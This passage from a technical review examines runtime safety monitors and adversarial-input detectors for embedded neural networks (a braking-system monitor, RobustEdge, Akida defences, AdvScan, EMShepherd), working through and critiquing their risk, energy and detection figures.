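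This example uses invented numbers and assumes independent errors to show how a monitor can make the car less safe. An object detector fails to detect 4% of hazards and misses its deadline on another 1%. The monitor fails to flag 70% of these failures.

| Arrangement | Overlooked | Too late | Object detector fails | Car doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 4% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Monitor on spare hardware | 4% | 1% | 5% | 3.5% |
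| Monitor on the same processor | 4% | 4% | 8% | 5.6% |

In the last row, the monitor's load raises missed deadlines from 1% to 4%. The monitor still catches 30% of failures, but there are so many more failures that the car would be safer without the monitor. The break-even point is about 3.1% missed deadlines.

Even on spare hardware, a monitor's false alarms can outweigh its benefit. Suppose that one image in ten shows a hazard and the object detector raises no false alarms. Without a monitor, the car fails to brake on 0.5% of all images, for a risk of 0.015. The monitor reduces the failures to 0.35% and the risk to 0.0105. But if it also flags 1% of the hazard-free images, those false alarms add 0.009, raising the total to 0.0195. This monitor reduces the risk only if it flags fewer than 0.5% of hazard-free images.

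### The search under a processor cap

Each layout has three structural settings: the image size for the object detector, the image size for the monitor, and the type of monitor. The monitor is either a β-VAE or the design from Cai and Koutsoukos, which rebuilds the whole image and measures the error. Testing a layout means training two networks and timing them on the board, so Yuhas and Easwaran use Bayesian optimisation to limit the number of tests:

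1. Train the object detector alone, find its lowest risk and record the average share of time that it occupies the GPU. This share becomes the cap for all layouts with a monitor.
2. Divide the range of image sizes into four parts and test five random layouts in each.
3. In each part, fit a statistical model that predicts the risk of untested layouts and the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. Choose the layout with the highest expected improvement, then train and time both networks.
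5. Try every alarm threshold. This is quick because the networks' scores stay the same, and only the cut-off changes.
6. Record the lowest risk. If the layout exceeds the cap, record a very high risk instead.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the risk stops falling.

A layout's expected improvement can be high because its predicted risk is low or because the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the lowest risk so far is 0.30. Layout A has a predicted risk of 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and layout B has a predicted risk of 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected improvement is about 0.011 for A and 0.031 for B, so the program tests B, although its predicted risk is higher. Searching each part separately makes the program less likely to settle on a layout that is better than similar layouts but not the best overall.

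The search found the best layout within 30 rounds in 75% of trials. A grid with the step sizes Yuhas and Easwaran used for comparison has 784 layouts.

The artificially high risk in step 6 could mislead the search. The statistical model assumes that similar layouts have similar risks, so assigning a high risk to a layout just above the cap also raises the predicted risk of layouts just below it, where the best layout turned out to be.

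The cap limits only average GPU time, so it allows occasional periods of overload. It also does not account for memory, which seemed to be a bottleneck in the robot demonstration.

### A 42.3% reduction in risk

Yuhas and Easwaran tested the method on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded 100 clips of 500 frames in a simulated town and added ten levels of rain, from 0% to 90%. The object detector, YOLOv7 tiny, and the monitor were both trained on images with at most 10% rain, and anything above that counted as out-of-distribution. The two networks shared the GPU of a Jetson Nano. The monitor always ran first, because YOLO would otherwise have occupied the GPU for almost the whole period.

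| | Object detector alone, 4 images/s | With monitor, 4 images/s | With monitor, 3 images/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.634 | 0.210 | 0.274 |
| Object detector's image size | 192×192 | 160×160 | 384×384 |
| Monitor's image size | none | 64×64 | 16×16 |
| Average GPU use | 92.5% | 92.3% | 66.5% |

The paper reports a reduction of 42.3%, which is the difference between the first two risks, 0.6337 and 0.2104. The reduction relative to the baseline is 66.8%, so the paper understates its result.

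The best layout gave the object detector 31% fewer pixels than before, which freed time for the monitor. Tuning the object detector first and adding a monitor later would have missed this layout. No layout was feasible at five images a second. The monitor that rebuilds the image always did worse than the β-VAE because it missed too many deadlines. Giving the two networks very small images raised the risk sharply. Yuhas and Easwaran warn that a monitor can increase risk unless the designer tunes both networks together, but they don't identify a specific layout that was riskier than having no monitor.

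The lowest risk found at three images a second was higher than at four. This is odd, because the best layout for four would also have been available at three, with more time to finish. Yuhas and Easwaran call the two results "on par". The search may have missed the better layout, or retraining may have produced slightly worse networks. Missed deadlines also prevent some false alarms in this model, so extra time isn't purely an advantage. Whatever the reason, differences of about 0.06 between layouts probably mean little.

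These figures reflect the test more than real driving. The test counts any vehicle or pedestrian in the picture as a "hazard", including a car parked far away. It also treats eight of the ten rain levels as unfamiliar, whereas most real driving is in ordinary weather. Yuhas and Easwaran report that needless braking accounts for most of the remaining risk of 0.210. Needless braking has a severity of 1, so it must occur on more than 10.5% of images. At four images a second, that is at least one needless braking order every 2.4 seconds on average, which no driver would accept.

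### Two problems in the printed formulas

The baseline formula counts all the object detector's missed deadlines, including those on empty roads, while the formula for the system with a monitor counts them only when there is a hazard. If Yuhas and Easwaran calculated the results this way, the baseline looks riskier than it is.

The second problem is in the probability that the car with a monitor fails to brake. In simpler notation, the paper prints

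$$P(E_0)=P(c)\left[P(s)-P(s\mid e)\right]+P(h)\,P(e\mid h)\,P(s\mid e)$$

where $c$ means that the object detector overlooks a hazard, $e$ that it misses its deadline, $h$ that there is a hazard, and $s$ that the monitor stays silent. If the monitor's silence doesn't depend on whether the object detector is late, the square bracket is zero and overlooked hazards drop out of the calculation. In the invented example, the formula gives 1% × 0.7 = 0.7% for a monitor on spare hardware, but the correct answer is 3.5%. The bracket should contain $P(s\mid\text{not }e)$, the probability of silence when the object detector finishes in time.

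Both mistakes would make the monitor look better than it is. They may be only in the paper and not in the code, which is public, so someone could check. Until someone does, the size of the risk reduction is uncertain, but the argument for tuning the two networks together doesn't depend on it.

### Errors that come in runs

The risk model treats every image as an independent trial. Yuhas and Easwaran concede that this is unrealistic, because rain hardly changes in a quarter of a second and each braking decision affects what the camera sees next.

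Suppose an object detector misses a car in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row from a given frame is 1 in 8,000. If each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance is about 1 in 31. The risk model gives both detectors the same score, but the second is far more dangerous. In one example, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assumes that the car loses track of a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses and crashes after five more, so a single missed frame does no harm.

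Simulations by Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, support this concern. They simulated a car following another vehicle and hid that vehicle from the driving software at random. Detecting it more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more, and a car with poor detection could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short. But when a pedestrian crossed the road, frequent brief losses of tracking prevented the software from estimating the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake.

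*The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for automated driving, deals with this by adding a step that converts error rates for single frames into rates for dangerous sequences. Yuhas and Easwaran's model would need a similar step. It would also have to cover late results, which may come in runs too. In the 2021 robot tests, at least two slow checks in a row preceded each of the five collisions.

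### Errors that the two networks share

The model also assumes that, when both networks finish in time, their results are independent. This is a strange assumption because a useful monitor has to raise more alarms when the object detector fails. If the results were strictly independent, the monitor would flag an image just as often when the object detector was right as when it was wrong, and braking at random equally often would work just as well.

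In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2% of images. A simple out-of-distribution monitor, based on properties such as brightness and the number of edges, reduced undetected errors to 16.1% of images but also rejected correct answers on 15.0% of images. It therefore flagged about 20% of the wrong answers and 19% of the right ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

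A second monitor, which examined the network's internal features, also caught about 20% of the wrong answers but rejected only 8% of the right ones. But on artificially damaged images, it caught far fewer errors than the first monitor. Dario and colleagues recommend using both kinds, although each monitor they added increased the number of correct answers rejected.

Yuhas and Easwaran's monitor probably does better than chance across their whole dataset, because they set the 10% rain limit at the point where YOLO's performance began to fall. If so, assuming independence underestimates the monitor's benefit. But the two networks were trained on the same clips and process the same image, so they could also fail on the same images. On a dry evening, for example, YOLO might miss a pedestrian in dark clothes and the monitor might not flag the image.

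The overlap between their failures can also change over time. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that used laser measurements. Training the network further sometimes made the monitor less effective, and it could make the car as a whole less safe even when the network on its own became safer.

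This can happen if the remaining hazards are the ones the monitor handles badly. Suppose a driver network causes 100 dangerous situations, 90 of them easy for the monitor and 10 hard. If the monitor prevents 95% of the easy crashes and 10% of the hard ones, 13.5 crashes remain on average. After more training, the network causes only 30 dangerous situations, but 20 of them are hard, and 18.5 crashes remain. A designer who updates the object detector therefore has to retest it with the monitor, even if the new version is better on its own.

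## RobustEdge and the energy cost of detection

The search for the emergency braking system limited processor time but not energy, which is often scarcer on a battery-powered device. In *RobustEdge*, Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) designed a detector for a camera that sends its pictures over Wi-Fi to a classifier in the cloud. The detector runs on the camera and blocks adversarial images, which saves the energy needed to send them. It is a separate network with three convolutional layers and about 6,000 weights, which take up 12 KB and fit even on a microcontroller. The detector uses nothing from the classifier, so the operator can replace the classifier without changing the detector.

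### The "energy" score

At each layer, the detector calculates a score that Moitra and colleagues call "energy". This is a statistic and has nothing to do with electrical energy. It is the average size of the layer's outputs, ignoring their signs:

$$E^l=\frac{|z_1|+|z_2|+\dots+|z_N|}{N}$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_N$ are the $N$ outputs of layer $l$ before the activation function. For example, a layer with four outputs, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0, has a score of 0.15.

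With an earlier version of the detector, Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, found that normal and adversarial images get different scores even without special training, but the difference is too small to be reliable. Training therefore gives each kind of image its own target, $\lambda_n$ for normal images and $\lambda_a$ for adversarial ones, and minimises the squared distance from it:

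$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}(E^l-\lambda_n)^2 & \text{for normal images}\\(E^l-\lambda_a)^2 & \text{for adversarial images}\end{cases}$$

In RobustEdge, the target score for normal images is 0.1 at every layer, and the target for adversarial images is 0.9 at the first layer, 1.3 at the second and 2 at the third. A first-layer score of 0.3 therefore gives a squared-error loss of 0.04 for a normal image and 0.36 for an adversarial one. The designer trains the first layer, freezes it and moves on to the next, so each layer further widens the gap between normal and adversarial scores. The adversarial training images come from PGD attacks on a separate network.

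### Stopping early

The detector doesn't always need all three layers. After training, the designer runs 1,000 normal images through it and sets the bounds at percentiles of their scores.

| Layer | Image passes below | Detector flags image above | Time so far on a Raspberry Pi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62nd percentile | 97th percentile | 0.3 ms |
| 2 | 62nd percentile | 97th percentile | 0.6 ms |
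| 3 | 92nd percentile | 92nd percentile | 1.3 ms |

An image that scores between the two bounds goes on to the next layer. The third layer has a single threshold, so it always gives an answer.

The average cost depends on how many images leave at each layer. Suppose that 60% leave at the first layer, 25% at the second and 15% at the third. The average time is then

$$0.60\times0.3+0.25\times0.6+0.15\times1.3=0.525\text{ ms}$$

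which is 60% less than running all three layers every time. If the images are harder to judge and the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, the average rises to 0.96 milliseconds. A gated device with a fixed deadline has to allow for 1.3 milliseconds in either case.

Moitra and colleagues measured a 66% saving on the Raspberry Pi. When they moved the lower bound closer to the final threshold, more images exited early and the detector used less energy, but it also missed more attacks.

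The bounds also determine the false positive rate. By design, the first layer flags about 3% of normal images and passes 35% to the second. If the scores at different layers were independent, the second and third layers would each add about 1%, for a total of 5%. The measured results fit this estimate. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, the share of normal images classified correctly fell from 62% to 59%, a loss of about 5% of the correct answers.

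### Which attacks it catches

The results below are for the 16-bit detector. TinyImagenet has 200 classes of slightly larger pictures. The last two columns show the share of attacked TinyImagenet images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector, if there is one, misses.

| Attack | AUC, CIFAR-100 | AUC, TinyImagenet | Successful attacks, no detector | Successful attacks, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
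| FGS | 0.972 | 0.978 | 89% | 0% |
| PGD | 0.978 | 0.977 | 95% | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.973 | 0.975 | 71% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.80 | 0.70 | 94% | 10% |
| AutoAttack | 0.80 | 0.71 | 77% | 18% |

The figures for the Carlini and Wagner attack are hard to reconcile. If successful attacks fell from 94% to 10%, the detector flagged at least 84% of the images. With about 6% of normal images flagged, the AUC would have to be at least 0.79, but the reported value is 0.70.

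Moitra and colleagues may have calculated the AUCs from yes-or-no decisions at one threshold. In their 2022 paper, AUC changes with the detector's threshold, whereas an ordinary AUC covers all thresholds. An AUC calculated at one threshold would be the average of the true positive rate and the share of normal images that pass. A detector that caught every attack and flagged 5% of normal images would then score 0.975, close to the highest values in the table. But if it flagged the same share of normal images, an AUC of 0.70 would mean that it caught only about 45% of the Carlini and Wagner images, which would make the conflict worse.

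The detector seems to respond mainly to the amount of noise in an image. It flags random noise as readily as PGD, and it does worse on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps its changes small. The 2022 version did no better than chance (AUC 0.5) on FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that will fool the classifier, and 92% of attacks on a known classifier still succeeded. The RobustEdge tests don't include FAB.

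None of these attackers knows about the detector. Moitra and colleagues use "white-box" for attacks made with the same network that produced the detector's training examples. An attacker who knew about the detector could add its score to the attack's objective and lower the score, since it is an average with a usable gradient. A network with 6,000 weights probably wouldn't resist this well.

The detector is easy to adapt. A detector trained on TinyImagenet also worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after Moitra and colleagues reset its bounds with 200 normal images from the new dataset. A detector trained on CIFAR-100 didn't transfer well to TinyImagenet.

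### When blocking images saves energy

DeepFense's performance-per-watt figures compare boards running the same defence. Moitra and colleagues instead add up the energy used for detection and for sending images, which shows whether the detector saves the camera energy overall.

RobustEdge simulates a 45-nanometre accelerator that loads the detector's weights from DRAM once and reuses them for every image. An adder totals the outputs as they leave the multipliers, and a comparator checks the score against the bounds. Sending one CIFAR image takes 6.8 millijoules, so blocking 10,000 adversarial images saves 68 joules. Detection used 1/25 of the energy of one earlier design and 1/64 of the energy of another. Those designs attach a detector partway through the classifier, and the comparison includes the energy used by the classifier layers before that point. For normal images, the classifier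 has to run those layers anyway.

Moitra and colleagues also claim that the cloud-edge system becomes more than 166 times as energy-efficient. This can't be true of the system's total energy use. Half of the test images were adversarial, so blocking them can at most halve the energy used to send images, and the energy used for detection falls by a factor of at most 64. The figure probably leaves out the energy used to send normal images, which a detector can't reduce.

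The test also contains far more attacks than a real camera would face. On the Raspberry Pi, the detector draws an extra 120 milliamps for about 0.44 milliseconds on average, and Wi-Fi draws 160 milliamps for 3.5 milliseconds. Checking an image therefore takes about 9% as much energy as sending it, so the detector saves energy only if at least about one image in eleven is adversarial. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would save energy only if checking an image took less than 6.8 microjoules. A dedicated accelerator might achieve that, but a Raspberry Pi uses far more.

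### A detector at the most sensitive layer

One of those two earlier designs comes from the same laboratory. Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, attach a small detector to the protected model and stop inference if it flags the image. They choose its position by a measure called adversarial noise sensitivity:

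$$ANS_l=\sqrt{(a^l_{adv}-a^l)^2}$$

Here $a^l$ is the activation of layer $l$ for a normal image and $a^l_{adv}$ is the activation for the altered version. A high value means the attack changes the layer a lot. Sterneck and colleagues don't specify how to combine a layer's many activations. If the designer adds up the squares, layers with more units tend to score higher.

In VGG19, the sensitivity peaked at layers 4 and 7. A detector after layer 7 caught attacks of varying strength better than one after layer 15, where sensitivity was low. Two positions are weak evidence for a ranking, and Sterneck and colleagues call the measure a heuristic. Layers 18 to 20 also scored high, but removing their units hardly affected the model's accuracy. An early detector also lets the device skip more layers after an alarm. Ptolemy instead saves work by examining only the last few layers, but by then inference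 is almost complete.

The detector has two dense layers. Reducing its numbers to 1 bit left its AUC at 1.0, although only on a PGD attack that was easy to detect. The protected model, ResNet18, needed 12 bits to keep its accuracy. Sterneck and colleagues estimated the energy for this combination with different shares of adversarial images:

| | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 6.93 J | 3.43 J | 10.36 J |
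| Detector, no attacks | 6.97 J | 3.93 J | 10.90 J |
| Detector, 1% attacks | 6.92 J | 3.90 J | 10.82 J |
| Detector, 99% attacks | 2.25 J | 0.65 J | 2.90 J |

When 1% of inputs are attacks, the detector saves a little arithmetic but raises total energy by about 4%, because it reads so much from memory. Interpolating between the rows gives a break-even point of about 7% attacks. This estimate assumes the detector catches every attack and never raises a false alarm. The memory formula also leaves out the number of output channels, so it counts the weights of only one filter per layer. The true break-even point could therefore be quite different.

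The detector also has serious weaknesses. When attackers altered the activations as well as the image, the AUC often fell to almost zero. Training the detector on such attacks mostly fixed this, but the scenario is strange, because someone who can rewrite activations inside the chip could probably change the network's answer directly. The failure on CIFAR-100 is more worrying, because the AUC was between 0 and 0.36 for attacks made on a substitute network, and the detector flagged nearly all normal images.

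### Precision changes how often inputs leave early

In RobustEdge, detectors with 8 bits or fewer used more energy than those with 12 or 16, because they missed more attacks and so fewer images exited early. Sterneck and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that low precision is an easy saving.

Zniber, Symons and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Optimization of Early-Exit Neural Networks for Multi-Core Edge Accelerators*, found a similar effect in an image classifier. Their network, based on MobileNetV2, has three intermediate exits and a final one, and classification stops at the first exit where confidence is high enough. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 at several precisions and simulated it on a four-core accelerator.

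| Precision of main network and exits | Leave at first exit | Reach last exit | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit and 32-bit | 34.2% | 23.4% | 88.5% | 4,921 |
| 8-bit and 8-bit | 25.5% | 28.1% | 88.5% | 467 |
| 8-bit and 4-bit | 24.2% | 31.4% | 88.5% | 489 |
| 4-bit and 8-bit | 22.7% | 36.6% | 87.8% | 215 |
| 4-bit and 4-bit | 31.5% | 32.5% | 86.0% | 186 |

The energy-delay product is energy multiplied by delay, averaged here over the exits according to the share of images that leave at each one. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes each operation much more efficient, but the average image needs about 12% more multiplications because it stays in the network longer. Reducing only the exits from 8 bits to 4 raises the energy-delay product by almost 5%. This small difference has no margin of error, so it could be partly due to chance. The measure also exaggerates the effect of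 late exits on battery life, because an image that takes twice as much energy and twice as long counts four times as much.

The position of the exits also matters. In one set of networks, moving the third exit back by one block made accuracy and resource use much worse. Zniber and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm to search for the number, position and depth of the exits, and they estimate the hardware resources each candidate would use. They reject any layout in which an exit adds too much computation or more than half the images reach the end of the network. The best networks use less than half the resources they would need without early exits.

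These results are for classification. A detector like RobustEdge instead sets its bounds at percentiles of normal scores, so if the designer recalculates them after quantisation, about 65% of normal images still leave at the first layer. The extra work at low precision must then come mainly from adversarial images whose scores have moved between the bounds. A designer would need to measure both groups at the final precision and weight them by how common attacks are in use.

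### Defences on the Akida chip

On most chips, every extra check takes extra energy. The Akida AKD1000 is a neuromorphic chip, which borrows some principles from the brain. It runs spiking networks, in which a neuron sends a signal, called a spike, only when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The chip calculates only when a spike arrives, so a defence that suppresses spikes can save energy.

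In *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, Kaczmarek (2026) added three defences, one after another, to a network that detects faults in simulated sensor data from a lunar rover. An attack succeeds if the network classifies a fault as normal operation.

| Defences | PGD succeeds | Shifted spikes succeed | Energy per inference | Relative spike activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
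| None | 82.1% | 75.8% | 48.2 µJ | 1.00 |
| Input | 45.9% | 35.0% | 51.4 µJ | 1.08 |
| Input and neurons | 32.1% | 30.2% | 49.8 µJ | 1.02 |
| Input, neurons and connections | 18.7% | 25.1% | 45.1 µJ | 0.94 |

The first defence represents the input as a set of probabilities for different spike patterns, so a slight change in timing has less effect. This produces more spikes and uses more energy. The second raises a neuron's threshold after each spike and then gradually lowers it, which damps rapid bursts. The third slows learning in connections whose weights have been changing erratically. Dividing energy by activity gives 47.6 to 48.8 microjoules in all four rows, so the number of spikes accounts for almost all of the difference in energy.

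The defences save energy in these measurements, but very little compared with what the whole device uses. *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025) reports that the same chip draws 911 milliwatts when idle, more than 93% of its total power. Kaczmarek's figures must exclude idle power, because 45 microjoules over 1.2 milliseconds is only 38 milliwatts. If the rover checks its sensors 200 times a second, the defences reduce the power for inference from 9.6 to 9.0 milliwatts, a saving of less than 0.1% of the total. *NAVIR* (2026) also lists high idle power among the chip's main limits. BrainChip's *Akida user guide* attributes the idle figure to the reference board, so a product with a leaner design might draw less.

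The measurements also leave out the part of the first defence that runs on a desktop computer, which encodes the input. Encoding takes about 0.08 milliseconds longer with the defence than without it. If the computer draws even 40 milliwatts more during that extra time, the added energy cancels the 3.1 microjoules saved on the chip.

It is also unclear how much of the defence ran on the chip. Kaczmarek describes "leaky" neurons, whose totals decay over time, and 4-bit weights. But according to the 2025 space study, the AKD1000 doesn't support leaky neurons. BrainChip also says that only the last layer can learn on the chip, with 1-bit weights and inputs.

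The attack results also need independent confirmation. Kaczmarek (2025), in *A Bio-Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Defense for Securing Spiking Neural Networks*, reports identical success rates and margins of error for PGD with 10 steps and with 20. Removing the third defence raises PGD's success rate by 22.5 points, to about 41%, but a later table gives 32.1% for the same combination. Kaczmarek also notes that each attack ran only once per example, without restarts, so a more persistent attacker could do better.

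Kaczmarek expects similar savings on other event-driven chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, but hasn't tested any. An ordinary GPU would gain little, because it generally performs the same multiplications whether an activation is zero or not. Kaczmarek attributes the saving on Akida partly to the defences filtering out hostile signals, but gives only one energy figure per configuration, without separating normal inputs from attacked ones. If the suppressed spikes come mostly from attacks, a rover that is rarely attacked would save less.

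## AdvScan and BARE-AI, which watch the hardware's own signals

The current a chip draws varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, so power measurements can reveal something about a network's activations. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses these measurements to detect adversarial examples on microcontrollers. It needs only the power measurement and the model's prediction, whereas RobustEdge's detector has to process every image.

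The method is meant for a company that buys a model as a compiled program, under a licence that hides the model's weights and activations. The company owns the board, so it can put a small resistor in the power supply line and record the voltage across it. The attacker can only send inputs to the device, but may know the model's weights and could be the supplier.

### From a power trace to a decision

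Before deployment, the company runs about 100 normal inputs from each class and records the voltage while the chip computes the model's last layer. A filter keeps only a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's activity shows up. Without the filter, single traces from normal and adversarial inputs looked much the same. For each class, AdvScan picks one filtered trace at random as the template and calculates how closely each of the others correlates with it.

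In service, AdvScan checks each input in four steps:

1. It records one trace of the last layer while the model classifies the input.
2. It applies the same filter.
3. It correlates the filtered trace with the template for the predicted class.
4. It uses a t-test to compare this correlation with those of the normal inputs, and flags the input if the p-value is below 0.00001.

Suppose normal pictures of deer correlate with the deer template at 0.90 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A normal picture at 0.88 is two standard deviations below the average and passes. An altered picture of a truck that the model misclassifies as a deer might correlate at 0.80, ten standard deviations below, so AdvScan flags it.

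The device can't be running the t-test formula exactly as printed. The formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of traces, which with 100 traces would flag nearly two thirds of normal inputs. Paul and Zuzak saw no false alarms, so their code presumably uses the undivided standard deviation, which would put the threshold about 4.7 standard deviations from the average.

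Paul and Zuzak chose the last layer because it gave the lowest p-values when they tried every layer of two models on an adversarial image. To find that layer in the trace, they had the chip send a signal at the layer's start and end. A buyer with a locked program can't add such signals and would have to find the layer by its pattern in a longer trace. Paul and Zuzak cite a method for this but did not test it with AdvScan.

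The templates also take up memory. A trace has 5,000 samples of two bytes each, so the templates for ten classes need 100 KB, which is a lot for a microcontroller.

The evidence that AdvScan detects abnormal activations is weaker than it looks. In one experiment, Paul and Zuzak altered handwritten 0s so that the model read them as 6s, and found that both the activations and the power traces were unusual. But they compared the activations with those of normal 0s. A normal 6 would also produce activations far from those of a 0, so this doesn't show that the altered images activate the network differently from real 6s. The power comparison is sounder, because it compares the traces with the template for 6.

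### What zero false alarms can prove

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers, an STM32F303RC and an STM32L562RE. Each ran three small models that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) and spoken commands. The adversarial inputs came from FGS, PGD and three versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack. In 318,400 tests, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms.

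Nearly all of those tests were attacks. The paper does not give the number of normal inputs, but the totals point to one. Each chip ran 46,000 tests for each of the two image models, which have ten classes, and 67,200 for the speech model, which has 12. These totals fit 100 normal inputs per class and 500 adversarial inputs for every pair of original and target classes:

$$10\times100+90\times500=46{,}000\qquad 12\times100+132\times500=67{,}200$$

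If so, there were 3,200 normal inputs on each chip, or 6,400 altogether.

Zero false alarms in 6,400 tests does not mean that the false alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 6,400 inputs, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 0.047%, with 95% confidence. If both chips ran the same 3,200 inputs, the tests were not fully independent, and 0.094% is a safer bound. A device that checks one sound every second makes 86,400 checks a day, so even a rate of 0.047% would mean about 40 false alarms a day.

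The bound is much weaker for a single class. AdvScan uses a separate template for each class on each chip, and tested each template on only 100 normal inputs. The false alarm rate for a particular word or kind of picture could therefore be as high as 3%.

The p-value threshold suggests a far lower rate, one false alarm in 100,000 checks. That figure holds only if the correlations still follow a bell curve 4.7 standard deviations from the average. Paul and Zuzak tested for a bell curve with about 100 values per class, which is too few to show whether the correlations follow one that far out.

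Temperature, ageing and changes to the hardware also affect power consumption. Paul and Zuzak recommend recording new templates periodically to keep such changes from causing false alarms. If the original normal inputs all ran under similar conditions, the bound may not hold for a device whose temperature varies widely from day to day.

### The time to record and compare a trace

The protected model takes 0.963 milliseconds per input. On the STM32F303RC, the chip's own analogue-to-digital converter records 5,000 samples in about the same time, while the model runs. Filtering, correlation and the t-test then take another 1.65 milliseconds, so detection ends at about 2.6 milliseconds. A device that withholds its output until then takes 2.7 times as long as an unprotected one.

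The device can also send the trace to a second microcontroller for checking. The transfer times below are calculated from the speed of each connection, not measured.

| Where the check runs | Sending the trace | Detection ends | Relative latency if gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chip | none | 2.6 ms | 2.7 |
| Second chip, SPI at 8 Mbit/s | 10 ms | 12.6 ms | 13 |
| Second chip, I²C at 400 kbit/s | 225 ms | 228 ms | 236 |
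| Second chip, UART at 115 kbit/s | 868 ms | 871 ms | 904 |

Passive operation avoids this delay because the output doesn't wait, but the slow UART link is still a bottleneck. If the model ran continuously, the link could carry the trace of only about one input in 900. Filtering the trace on the first chip and sending only the correlation would remove most of the transfer time, but that chip would then do much of the work meant for the second.

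The relative latency of 2.7 probably applies only to a very small model. Paul and Zuzak do not name the model that takes 0.963 milliseconds, but it is almost certainly not ResNet-20, the CIFAR-10 network. ResNet-20 needs about 41 million multiplications per image, far more than these chips can do in a millisecond. The check takes the same time for any trace of 5,000 samples, so it would add well under 1% to the running time of a model that takes half a second.

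The single-chip version raises a more serious doubt. Recording a 26.25 MHz signal properly requires more than 52.5 million samples a second. The external converter takes 105 million samples a second, but the converters built into the two microcontrollers take only about 5 million. At that rate, the signal would appear at a false, much lower frequency, and the filter as described would not work. The detection results therefore probably come from the external converter, while the 2.6-millisecond figure is based on the built-in one. A designer would need to measure accuracy and latency on the same setup.

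### An attacker who only shrinks the change

Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows AdvScan's threshold. The attacker starts with a large change to the input and reduces the change until AdvScan stops flagging the input. In all 500 runs of each attack, the model was classifying the input correctly again by the time AdvScan stopped flagging it.

This attack is weak because it is not designed to make the power trace look normal. An adversarial input escapes if its trace resembles those of normal inputs from the target class. Shrinking the change does not increase that resemblance and mainly moves the input back towards its original class. The steps are also coarse. For FGS and PGD, the size of the change drops from 0.05 to 0.01, so the search would miss an input that escaped at 0.03.

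A stronger attack would need no power measurements. To attack Ptolemy, Gan and colleagues altered an image until its activations matched those of a normal image from another class. An attacker with the model's weights could try the same on AdvScan, and would only have to match the activations that enter the last layer. The chip would then do almost the same multiplications in that layer as for the normal image, so the power trace should be almost the same. Paul and Zuzak allow the attacker to have the weights in their scenario, so this is the most important attack to test.

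### EMShepherd and electromagnetic emissions

In *EMShepherd*, Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023) had earlier detected adversarial examples with a probe that picks up a chip's electromagnetic emissions. The detector has no electrical connection to the device and does not slow it down. They tested it on an FPGA accelerator running at 150 MHz.

EMShepherd splits each recording into segments that correspond to parts of the model's computation. For each segment, a small network predicts the input's class from the emissions alone. These predictions are often wrong, with accuracies from 10% to 70% on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. But normal inputs of the same class tend to produce similar patterns of predictions. A variational autoencoder for each class learns to reconstruct these patterns, and the detector flags an input if its pattern doesn't fit the class the protected model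 predicted. Like AdvScan, EMShepherd learns only from normal inputs.

At a false positive rate of 10%, EMShepherd caught 94% of Carlini and Wagner images and 91% of PGD images on average. It caught 100% for several target classes, such as trousers, but only 66% to 75% for T-shirts and shirts. The protected model often confuses these two classes, so their emissions probably look alike.

The result arrives 169 milliseconds after the model has finished. Ding and colleagues also recorded the emissions with a laboratory oscilloscope, which is far from embedded equipment. When they reduced the sampling rate from 2 billion to 1 billion samples a second, the accuracy of the first segment's network fell from 65% to 32%.

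The difference in hardware could partly explain AdvScan's much better results. A microcontroller does only one or two multiplications at a time, while this accelerator can do up to 1,600 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, and their emissions blend together. It is still surprising that AdvScan had almost no trouble with CIFAR-10, where several classes also look alike, so another group needs to test the result.

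Ding and colleagues write that an adaptive attack on EMShepherd would be "extremely hard" because emissions depend on the computation in a complicated way, but they did not try one. An attacker could avoid this difficulty here too by matching the activations of a normal image, but would probably have to match several layers, since EMShepherd checks more than the last one.

### Checksums for the weights

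Power traces and emissions can reveal a bad input, but an attacker can also damage the model itself by flipping bits in its stored weights. The usual attack, progressive bit search, repeatedly flips the bit whose change would raise the model's loss most. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

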